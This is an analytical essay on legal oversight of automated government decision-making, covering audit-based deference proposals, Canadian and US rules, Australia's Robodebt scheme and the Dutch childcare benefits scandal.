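Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts with decisions about AI itself. A company might let an AI system propose when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, choose where to send its safety testers, or share out computing power among users. Legislatures were in a similar position when they gave power to expert bodies that knew more than they did and might drift from their purpose. Caputo draws five lessons from how administrative law handled this:

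- It is possible to empower an expert body and still oversee it.
- Delegations should be specific and limited, and people may need to keep some decisions, such as thresholds for critical risks, under close control.
- Procedure, including a duty to give true reasons, can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.
- The people affected should take part, because it makes decisions more legitimate and they know things that the decision-maker does not.
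- Relying on someone else's greater competence is not always a bad idea.

Caputo presents these lessons as a starting point and gives no precise rule for when to delegate. The lesson about procedure depends on an AI system giving its true reasons, and Caputo is more doubtful about that in a 2026 article on the "fourth settlement". Caputo warns that making public bodies explain AI-assisted decisions in the traditional way would invite explanations made up afterwards, and argues that courts should instead look at how thoroughly the public body tested the system.

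Under this approach, a public body would compile a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would state what the system is for, whether it advises or decides, and what data went into it. It would report how well the system performs for different groups and types of case, and what happened when testers tried to make it fail. It would also contain a monitoring plan, a log of changes, the names of the responsible officials and any limits that the supplier puts on inspection. It would address whether human reviewers use their discretion, which is much more revealing than whether they have any. The dossier would become part of the official record, so claimants could challenge a decision in court on the ground that the testing behind it was inadequate.

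Caputo would require a public body to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change to the system is "material". A change could be material because it alters how many people succeed, which factors drive the results, how different groups fare or the basic design of the system. If an update raised the agent's refusals from 40,000 to 46,000 on the same files, the office would have changed the rule in practice, even though the Act and the guidance had not changed. A new prompt could have the same effect, so it would be sensible to apply the requirement to prompts as well as models.

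In return for this work, public bodies would get what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If a public body had met the testing standards and someone independent had verified this, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. Each public body would have its own auditors, with outside checks by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. A central office would review the systems with the greatest effects. If a court found a system unlawful, it might leave past decisions in place while the public body fixed the system. Caputo thinks the court might have to cancel those decisions, however, if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

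One objection is that this adds more paperwork to a government that already has too much. Caputo replies that one audit can serve many decisions, but accepts that the proposal fails if auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems. Suppose an audit of the heating grant agent costs £200,000 and the agent handles 400,000 claims a year. A single annual audit would cost 50p a claim. If the supplier changes the model every month and each change needs a new audit, the cost rises to £6 a claim. The proposal is therefore much easier to afford if the office can insist on a stable version of the model.

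Caputo expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions that involve little discretion, and would keep it from settling major conflicts of values. Mr Novak's waiver is one of thousands of small decisions that each involve a good deal of judgement, so it fits neither description.

### Canada's tiers and the American memorandum

Canada has required something like a dossier since 2020. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the results. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, from little impact (level I) to very high impact (level IV), and higher levels require more safeguards.

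The American equivalent is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget that is usually called M-25-21. It sets seven minimum practices, including an impact assessment, for uses that the federal inventory labels "high-impact". The table uses the 2023 Canadian text.

| | Canada's Directive | US memorandum M-25-21 |
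|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None at level I; plain-language notice from level II; published details of the system at levels III and IV | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human decision | Optional at levels I and II; a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV | "Human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Review and appeal | Departments must offer whatever recourse already applies, at every level | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
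| Independent scrutiny | Published review by qualified experts from level II | A reviewer inside the public body who did not work on the system |

The lack of a notice requirement in the American memorandum, M-25-21, matters because people who don't know that an AI system was involved will not think to challenge it. The Biden administration's memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced, required public bodies to notify people whom AI harmed. M-25-21 also lets a public body's chief AI officer waive any of the practices that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but the body must publish a summary of each waiver.

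The Canadian rules cover more systems than the American ones. They apply even when a system only gives an officer a summary or recommendation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. So an office cannot avoid them by having a caseworker click "approve", as it might under the American "principal basis" test. The Canadian rules also cover small live pilots, which can be exempt in the United States, and fixed-rule programs that replace human judgement. M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it might not cover a federal version of MiDAS. But Canada's Directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority.

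The Canadian level depends on a questionnaire with lenient scoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives up to 169 points for risk and up to 77 for precautions that reduce it. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the heating grant agent scores 90 points for risk. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it in level III, where a person must make every final decision. If the office earns 62 points for its precautions, it can cut the 90 to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the agent in level II and allows it to refuse Mrs Ahmed by itself. The instructions also tell departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department can get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer to a question about risk.

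The Directive deliberately lets an office do without a human decision-maker if it tests and consults enough, which is a small-scale example of this view. Whether this is good for claimants depends on how well the precautions work. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the Directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring. An earlier consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, proposed that departments record complaints and every time an official overrides the system. Those records would help show whether a system that looked safe on the questionnaire was safe in use.

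Neither set of rules gives Mrs Ahmed much that she can enforce in court. The American memorandum expressly creates no rights for the public, and the Canadian Directive leaves sanctions to the government's internal management. Both governments mostly rely on departments to police themselves, which is why Caputo wants the dossier to have a basis in statute.

### A good average and a wrong decision

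The 2,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example are only 0.5% of 400,000 claims. If the agent made no other mistakes, auditors could truthfully report that it was 99.5% accurate, a rate many offices would welcome. But if Mrs Ahmed is one of the 2,000, the Act still entitles her to £300, and the other 398,000 decisions have no bearing on whether a pension lump sum is income.

The Supreme Court accepted in *Mathews* that due process depends on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But the Court used averages to choose a procedure for everyone, and the claimant, Eldridge, could still have a hearing on his own medical evidence. Deferring to audits would be dangerous if judges treated a good test result as evidence that a particular refusal was right.

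Auditors can partly address this by sampling refusals rather than all claims. In a random sample of 1,000 claims, they would expect to find five wrongful refusals, two or three of them over lump sums, which could easily look like chance. In a sample of 1,000 refusals, they would expect 50 wrongful ones, about 25 of them over lump sums, and should notice the pattern. They would also need to run the same file through the agent several times, because it may follow one passage of guidance on one run and the other on the next.

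A bigger difficulty is deciding which answers count as correct. If the auditors mark the agent against the decisions of officials who, like the agent, treat lump sums as income, all of those 1,000 mistakes will pass as correct and the agent's score will go up. More testing won't help, because the officials have misread the law. An audit of MiDAS by people who thought it was right to average quarterly pay would have had the same problem.

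A claimant who thinks the officials are wrong therefore needs a way to challenge them without relying on the dossier. Few pensioners can hire an expert to find a flaw in a model's test results when only £300 is at stake. Citron recognised this problem and argued that when courts weigh the cost of examining a system in one person's case, they should count the benefit to everyone else. A cheap appeal to a tribunal would be simpler. The tribunal could decide whether lump sums count as income, and the auditors could then check the agent's decisions against that ruling. But the tribunal can rule only if at least one of the 1,000 people who received the wrong letter appeals.

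## Robodebt, and whether appeals can stop a system that is wrong in thousands of cases

When one person wins an appeal against a rule that is wrong for thousands of people, the others benefit only if the public body applies the ruling to them too. In Robodebt, hundreds of Australians appealed against demands to repay welfare benefits, and most won. The department recalculated their debts but kept using the same unlawful method on other people until November 2019.

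### How averaging invented income

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported for each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, with tax office records of what their employers had paid them over the whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt worked. The system divided a person's yearly pay equally among the 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the system treated that income as under-reported. The department invited the person to prove otherwise, and demanded money back from anyone who didn't.

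Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The system therefore counts A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

Averaging also understates her earnings by A$13,000 during the months she worked. But she received no benefits then, so that mistake doesn't reduce her debt. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, the department will ask her for A$6,500 that she does not owe.

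The method works only for people with steady pay. According to Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had steady pay. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in Austaxpolicy that Parliament had changed the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. Those who did were especially likely to have the uneven earnings that the system wrongly treated as under-reporting.

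Officials had some warning of this. A summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 Human Services analysis that compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% were different.

Averaging was sometimes lawful. Before Robodebt, officials occasionally used it when they had other evidence that someone's pay was regular, usually with that person's agreement. Robodebt used it without that evidence.

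### Who had to prove the debt

Someone who claims that another person owes them money normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this burden. Recipients had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights, in some cases as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. The department had legal powers to obtain pay records, but it left this to the recipients, who had no such powers and might have thrown out their payslips years before.

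In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Some may have moved house, been ill or failed to understand the letter. In the full scheme, the department could still use averaging to calculate a debt for someone who had not replied.

The department said that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the other 20% as the error rate. The true error rate could have been much higher, because a "debt" could be based only on averaged income and an unanswered letter.

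The department's chief lawyer defended the method on the grounds that officials may rely on the best evidence available, and that people had a chance to supply better evidence. The Royal Commission replied that the evidence must be able to support the decision. A yearly total of A$26,000 cannot show that the woman in the example earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight, even if the office has no other document. Her failure to reply is only weak evidence of a debt, since people who owe nothing also fail to answer letters.

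### The staff who left the process and came back

From 1 July 2015, while engineers built the online system, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that already used averaging far more than before. Once the online system went live on 11 July 2016, it acted on mismatches between the tax data and a person's reports, and staff no longer reviewed each one first.

The department designed the system to make people use a website instead of talking to an official. According to Carney, at one stage it deliberately left its phone number off the notices. Officials had previously raised about 20,000 debts a year. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by Christmas 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Not all of these notices led to a debt.

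In February 2017, after a wave of public criticism, the minister reintroduced some human work by requiring staff to complete a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The department also suspended averaging until August for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished their review. But in the three financial years from 2017–18, between 52% and 66% of debts still used averaging.

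For more than half the time the online scheme ran, it had a person in the process, who applied the same unlawful rule. Most of those affected received their demands in this later period, according to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission.

### Hundreds of rulings, one case at a time

People who disputed a debt had to ask the department to reconsider, which could involve two internal reviews, before they could seek merits review at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) concedes that the tribunal generally did not fail people who had the stamina to get there.

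Carney estimates that only one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted the method in 114. Recipients therefore won 79% of these cases. The two figures also imply that about one debt in 1,500 reached a decision, slightly more than Carney's estimate.

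Carney, a law professor who was also a member of the tribunal, ruled on 8 March 2017 that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He told the department to recalculate the person's debt from actual fortnightly pay records. He made four more rulings against the scheme that year. A lawyer at Human Services examined the March decision and found no legal error that would justify an appeal. The department still treated the ruling as if it applied only to one person.

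The tribunal's structure made it easy to keep the question of Robodebt's legality out of public view. Its first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas an appeal to the second tier would have led to a public ruling. Austaxpolicy could find only one second-tier decision, in a case brought by a recipient who believed that even the recalculated debt was too high. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, started an appeal against a May 2018 ruling but dropped it after a lawyer noted that it would make the legal question public.

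As a result, people disputing a debt could not cite earlier victories, and tribunal members might not know of one another's rulings. This helps explain the 114 decisions in the department's favour, which the Royal Commission found had not considered the relevant law. Human Services then cited the disagreement among members as a reason to carry on, although it had helped cause that disagreement by not telling members about the cases it had lost.

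The department rarely defended the method on its merits either. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services after the change of government, told Parliament that in more than 500 tribunal cases the department's lawyers had never cited a law that supported averaging. His speech, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, was an attack on political opponents, but Austaxpolicy similarly reports that in early 2017 the tribunal asked for a written argument that the debts were lawful and did not get one.

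Officials noticed that they were losing cases. The exhibits listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include a departmental email whose subject line mentions a third lost case and adds "now there's a fourth!" Staff compiled summaries of the rulings, and these went to the chief lawyer in April and May 2017.

But the official in charge of appeals had not read the March decision. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she told the Royal Commission her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is reasonable, but her own staff's summaries had picked out the decisions that mattered.

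### What the lawyers had advised

The government had already heard most of what the tribunal told it from its own lawyers. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income.

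The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice. The department later handed it over with a new, contradictory opinion and a false account of how the scheme had changed between the two. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that Robodebt was lawful, and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence.

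Carney left the tribunal in September 2017, when the government did not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. He could now criticise the scheme publicly, and his April 2018 article helped prompt Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In a draft that August, the firm advised that the department could not use averaging in this way. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the government kept raising debts under the scheme for more than a year.

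In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It concluded that one had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and that the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including the former minister Scott Morrison.

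### How the scheme ended, and what it cost

In February 2019 a recipient named Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a judgment would be public and binding. Five days later the department recalculated the debt. The Royal Commission thought the department was trying to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, said that parts of the method did not comply with the law. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim. The government conceded in November and abandoned the scheme the next morning, according to Carney (2020). Later that month the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that her debt was invalid. In four years, no court had held a contested hearing on whether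 averaging was lawful.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Altogether, it had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion.

A class action led to a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account, and the government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million in September 2025. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved the second settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of that settlement, or A$3,800 each on average. They were due to be paid by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

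News reports put the cost of Robodebt at A$2.4 billion, the sum of the repayments, cancelled debts and settlements. In 2023 the Royal Commission instead calculated the scheme's effect on the budget. The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion. It saved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up, a net loss of A$565 million.

The scheme also caused distress that these sums don't measure. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

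### A failure of law or a failure of automation?

Some people think Robodebt was a failure of legality and honesty, and that the computer only made an existing wrong bigger. The legal advice against averaging came before the online system. Staff used averaging in the manual version of 2015 and were involved again after February 2017. The system worked as officials intended, and officials concealed the problem from cabinet and the Ombudsman. If this view is right, a public body that obeys the law and tells the truth faces little risk from a similar system.

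Others blame the automation. The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" at the outset a key factor in the harm. Before Robodebt, an official considering using an average would normally look for evidence that the person's pay was regular. That took time, which limited how many debts the department could raise. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, the department would have needed almost 40 years to raise 794,000 debts.

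The legal explanation better explains why the debts were wrong and why they continued. Putting people back into the process did not make averaging lawful, and there is no reason to think more careful programming would have. But automation explains why there were so many debts. It made weak evidence easy to act on and let the department send demands faster than people could challenge them.

Dishonesty can't fully explain why the appeals failed, because appeals also miss honest mistakes. Between 2004 and 2020, the same benefits system often assigned people's earnings to the wrong days when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. Carney describes the error as unintentional and undetected. The tribunal did not rule against it until August 2024, and the government later set up a compensation scheme costing A$286 million. The error might add or remove a small amount in a fortnight, so few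 people would have had a reason to appeal even if they had known about it.

Some harmful steps can't be appealed. Australia's system for penalising unemployed people who miss appointments uses an app that records demerit points. Demerit points and suspensions do not count as final decisions, so a tribunal generally cannot review them. People must also have 28 days to get back in touch before they lose their benefits, but the system counted from the missed appointment instead of the first notice about it. By one estimate that Carney cites, this put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments too early. The Ombudsman and an outside consultancy exposed much of what was wrong.

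### What would make an appeal count for everyone

If the main problem was officials who ignored the law, the remedy is to make their defeats public and force them to respond, and test cases are one way to do this. Courts are reluctant to decide a case when the claimant has nothing left to win, so a public body can protect a bad rule by cancelling the debt of anyone who sues. Parliament could let the court continue whenever the body is still applying the rule to other people. Judges may object that a claimant with nothing at stake will argue the case poorly. In a class action, the claimants still have something at stake, because the government cannot quietly settle with half a million people.

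The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing first-tier tribunal decisions that reach important legal conclusions, and creating a system for bringing them to senior officials' attention. A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. Carney says it can no longer keep adverse first-tier rulings from the public, and its leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers, department heads or an advisory council. He thinks individual appeals now work well but mass errors still lack a proper remedy, because the tribunal learns of them only if enough people appeal.

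Publishing the rulings would not have forced Human Services to change anything. That would have required a duty to correct similar cases. For example, a public body that lost on a general point could be given 60 days either to appeal or to stop using the rule and reopen the decisions that relied on it. Under that duty, the department would have had to choose by early May 2017, after Carney's ruling of 8 March. This was two and a half years before it stopped averaging income.

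A single tribunal member can be wrong, and 114 decisions accepted averaging, but the department could keep its rule if it appealed and won. It might have to stop collecting disputed debts in the meantime, and some people who owed money would pay later. These seem like small drawbacks when the alternative is taking money from people who owe nothing.

Those who blame automation will reply that 60 days is too long. At 20,000 notices a week, a system sends about 170,000 in that time, and may send several hundred thousand before the first appeal is decided. They would want a body with the power to suspend the system as soon as early cases suggest a common error. They would also want the department to prove each debt before it sends a demand, which, unlike a better appeal, would protect people who never reply.

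An AI agent could help an office correct similar cases faster. After a ruling that pension lump sums are not income, the heating grant office could have the agent recheck all 40,000 refusals within days. But the office would first have to know which refusals the ruling affects. The Robodebt debts at least shared one formula, although the Royal Commission's staff still had to search tribunal cases by hand because nobody had labelled the relevant ones. If the agent followed one passage of guidance for Mrs Ahmed and another for her neighbour, the office would need a record of which passage it used in each case. Otherwise it would have to reopen every refusal that might involve a lump sum, or leave the other people affected to appeal for themselves.

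## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and whether officials and courts correct a harsh system

People who appealed against a Robodebt demand usually won, but the department kept its rule. By contrast, when Dutch parents had to repay childcare benefits, the highest administrative court read the law as harshly as the tax authority did, and the lower courts generally followed its published rulings. Officials also reviewed individual files throughout, so the case is a good test of whether human authority softens a harsh system.

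Accounts of the scandal often conflate a strict reading of the benefits statute, fraud teams that acted against whole groups of parents, and a computer model that selected applications for checking. A parent could face one of these without the others.

### How a €900 shortfall becomes a €32,400 debt

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on an estimate, and later works out what the parent was entitled to. Parents have to pay part of the childcare cost.

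The statute tied the benefit to a parent's childcare costs. The tax authority concluded that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of those costs was entitled to nothing. Under another provision, a parent owed any overpayment in full, and the authority concluded that it had to recover all of it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the fault could be as small as a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's share.

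Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90% of this, or €10,800, and she should pay the other €1,200. For three years she pays €300 a year too little, so only €11,700 of each year's costs are paid. If her benefit were 90% of that amount, she would be entitled to €10,530 a year and would have to repay €270 a year, or €810 in total. On the tax authority's reading, she was entitled to nothing and owes €32,400, which is 40 times as much.

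Repaying that debt over the usual two years comes to €1,350 a month. If officials decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, she could not get a payment plan adjusted to her income. The authority could also deduct the debt from her later childcare benefit and from her help with rent and health insurance.

Real debts could be much larger. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother had twice lost her home. Van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026) reports that the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight years. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court found that the debts had mounted rapidly because the tax authority kept deducting them from her new benefits. The judges called the case exceptional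 even for this scandal and did not extend their ruling to other children.

### Fraud teams that acted against whole groups

In 2013 a political uproar broke out over a fraud in which Bulgarians registered briefly in the Netherlands to collect benefits. The tax authority set up teams to pursue anyone who helped others cheat, including bureaus that matched families with childminders. When a team suspected a bureau, it could stop the benefits of the bureau's clients and leave each family to prove it was entitled to them.

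The Dutch National Ombudsman examined one of these cases in a 2017 report on 232 families. The tax authority had stopped their payments in 2014. Families sent in documents, but officials did not make clear what was still missing.

At least one official objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating parents.

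In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, she lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They asked for too many documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They did not ask for more information when something was missing.
- They refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

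All five describe what officials did, and they could have done any of it without a computer model.

### The model that chose whom to check

According to Amnesty International, the model that the tax authority adopted in 2013 scored applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. The model was "self-learning", meaning it could change how it worked in response to experience without a programmer writing each change.

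According to Amnesty, one of the scoring system's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database instead names dual nationality as a major risk indicator, along with low income. The difference matters for a mother with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality, who would be a "yes" on the input Amnesty describes and so would not have gotten a higher score from it.

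She could still have faced discrimination elsewhere in the tax authority. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it stopped needing them. Officials had also used nationality, separately from the model, to look for organised fraud.

Applications with high scores went to an official for manual review, but the official could not see what information had produced the scores. Meanwhile, the parents' benefits stopped and they had to send in more evidence. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the tax authority consistently refused to explain.

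The secrecy made the human review much less useful. If officials had known that a parent scored highly because she was not Dutch, they might have discounted the score, or at least asked a lawyer about it. Because they knew only that something was suspicious, they had an obvious reason to ask for every document, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any fault in those documents could cost the parent her whole benefit.

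A risk of inaccuracy is also different from a risk of fraud, because someone who reads Dutch poorly might make more honest mistakes on a complicated form. The tax authority could have used the same scores to decide whom to call and help. But Amnesty explains that the authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, which gave it a reason to prefer large repayments over accurate ones.

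The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to be selected for checks or enforcement. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the gaps were larger for some kinds of check. The twofold figure covers the tax authority's whole approach, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using citizenship as an input.

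### Why the judges upheld the rule

Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases. For years the division accepted both parts of the tax authority's reading.

Dutch administrative law has a principle of proportionality: the harm a decision does to someone must not be out of proportion to its purpose. But the principle applies only to choices that a statute leaves to the public body. The judges had read the repayment provision as mandatory, which left the tax authority no choice, so they did not think the principle applied.

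Dutch judges can also do little about a harsh statute on constitutional grounds, because Article 120 of the constitution forbids them to review whether Acts of Parliament comply with it, according to van Vugt in *Netherlands*. Parliament had spent years demanding firmness against fraud, so judges had reason to think the harshness was deliberate. A court that softens a statute for sympathetic parents has to explain why it may overrule elected politicians and why the next claimant should not get the same treatment.

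This defence became much weaker on 23 October 2019, when the division reinterpreted the same wording. It now held that the provision settled how much a parent owed but did not oblige the tax authority to collect all of it. The authority therefore had discretion and had to weigh the effect on the family. The division also held that a parent who had paid part of her costs could receive a proportionate benefit. In the earlier example, the mother's debt would fall from €32,400 to €810.

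Verfassungsblog (2021) notes that the judges began to consider proportionality only after years of applying the law strictly. If they could interpret the law this way in 2019, they could have done so in 2014. By 2019 journalists and members of parliament had been exposing the parents' treatment for more than a year, and that publicity may have swayed the judges more than thousands of earlier files had.

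In a November 2021 report on its own role, the division accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. The district courts had reviewed their own role a month earlier and found that they had mostly followed the higher court, although some judges had looked for ways to avoid doing so. *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews, 2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority accused the Council of State of discrimination. The strict reading applied to every parent, but officials and a model had selected the families in these cases partly by nationality.

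A duty to apply court rulings to similar cases might have ended Robodebt two years early, but it would not have helped these parents, because officials were already following the highest court's rulings.

### Inquiries, fines and a resignation

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised parliament for writing harsh legislation and judges for upholding harsher treatment than the statute required. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but Rutte also led the next government.

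The speaker of the lower house then asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, why checks on power had failed and left the citizen "crushed in the middle" (request quoted in Venice Commission, 2021). The commission found "serious and systemic" failings in all branches of government but thought that the rule of law had worked in the end, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021). Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) called the opinion evasive. The commission's conclusion seems generous, because the ordinary route of objection and appeal failed most parents for about a decade. The Ombudsman, a few members of parliament, the parents' lawyers and the press did much to expose the scandal.

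The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud, which covered much more than childcare benefits. The finance minister had to pay both fines, so in effect one part of the state paid another.

A second parliamentary inquiry examined three decades of Dutch anti-fraud policy. Its February 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

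### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to parliament. Each receives at least €30,000 in basic compensation. About 60% received exactly that, and the average is about €40,400. By then the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation, out of a total budget of €11.3 billion.

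The number of victims is in dispute. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, according to a government letter to the Dutch parliament. Officials at first rejected 14,805 parents but recognised them as victims after a full assessment. But the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not victims. In many cases, the government had assumed that the tax authority stopped parents' benefits without writing to them first. Government auditors have since confirmed that records of the letters exist and are accurate, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

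Palmen rejects the figure. She argues that the records show a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied, and that officials may have been biased against the same parent in other ways. She refuses to reopen the cases because doing so would frighten families and delay the operation. Both sides could be partly right, because an accurate record of letters would undermine some claims but could not show that officials then treated the parent fairly. The number of people the state has recognised, 43,753, is therefore an uncertain guide to how many it harmed.

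Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a house or job. About 16,000 were waiting for a decision on such a claim, according to the Council of State's summary of two rulings of 2 December, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026). The judges could not work out a realistic deadline, so they kept the statutory two weeks, although they know the benefits office cannot meet it. Until June 2027 the office will pay no penalty for missing that deadline, because the judges think penalties don't speed up its decisions.

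Even judges who now want to help the parents cannot make an overloaded compensation office work faster. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed the date in 14,083 of those cases, or 79%. The government wants to finish paying parents by the end of 2027 but probably won't, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

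### How much harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty blames the model for racial profiling and for decisions that nobody could explain or contest, but not for all the harm. Some of the other evidence suggests that the law and the officials caused part of it. In 2007, six years before the model existed, the tax authority began recovering money from the mother in the Hague case. The fraud teams could also pick a bureau and stop its clients' payments without any score.

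A rough formula helps to separate the causes. A family's expected debt is *s* × *f* × *R*, where *s* is the chance that the tax authority checks the family, *f* is the chance that a check finds a fault, and *R* is the amount the family must then repay.

Suppose a quarter of checks find a fault, and the model gives Dutch parents a 2% chance of being checked and parents without Dutch citizenship a 4% chance. The table uses the repayments from the earlier example.

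| | Chance of a check | Expected debt, all-or-nothing rule | Expected debt, proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parent | 2% | €162 | €4 |
| Parent without Dutch citizenship | 4% | €324 | €8 |
| Client of a suspected bureau | 100% | €8,100 | €203 |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the effect of each cause. The model doubles the expected debt of a parent without Dutch citizenship under either rule. The all-or-nothing reading multiplies everyone's expected debt by 40. The fraud teams had the largest effect on the families they picked, and officials who refused benefits over the slightest irregularity would have raised *f* well above a quarter.

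The formula leaves out some of the model's harm. A parent without Dutch citizenship whose payments stopped for months during a check could fall behind with her rent even if the official found nothing wrong. Discrimination is also wrong in itself. If officials found more faults because they had become stricter, a model trained on their findings could have sent them more similar parents to check.

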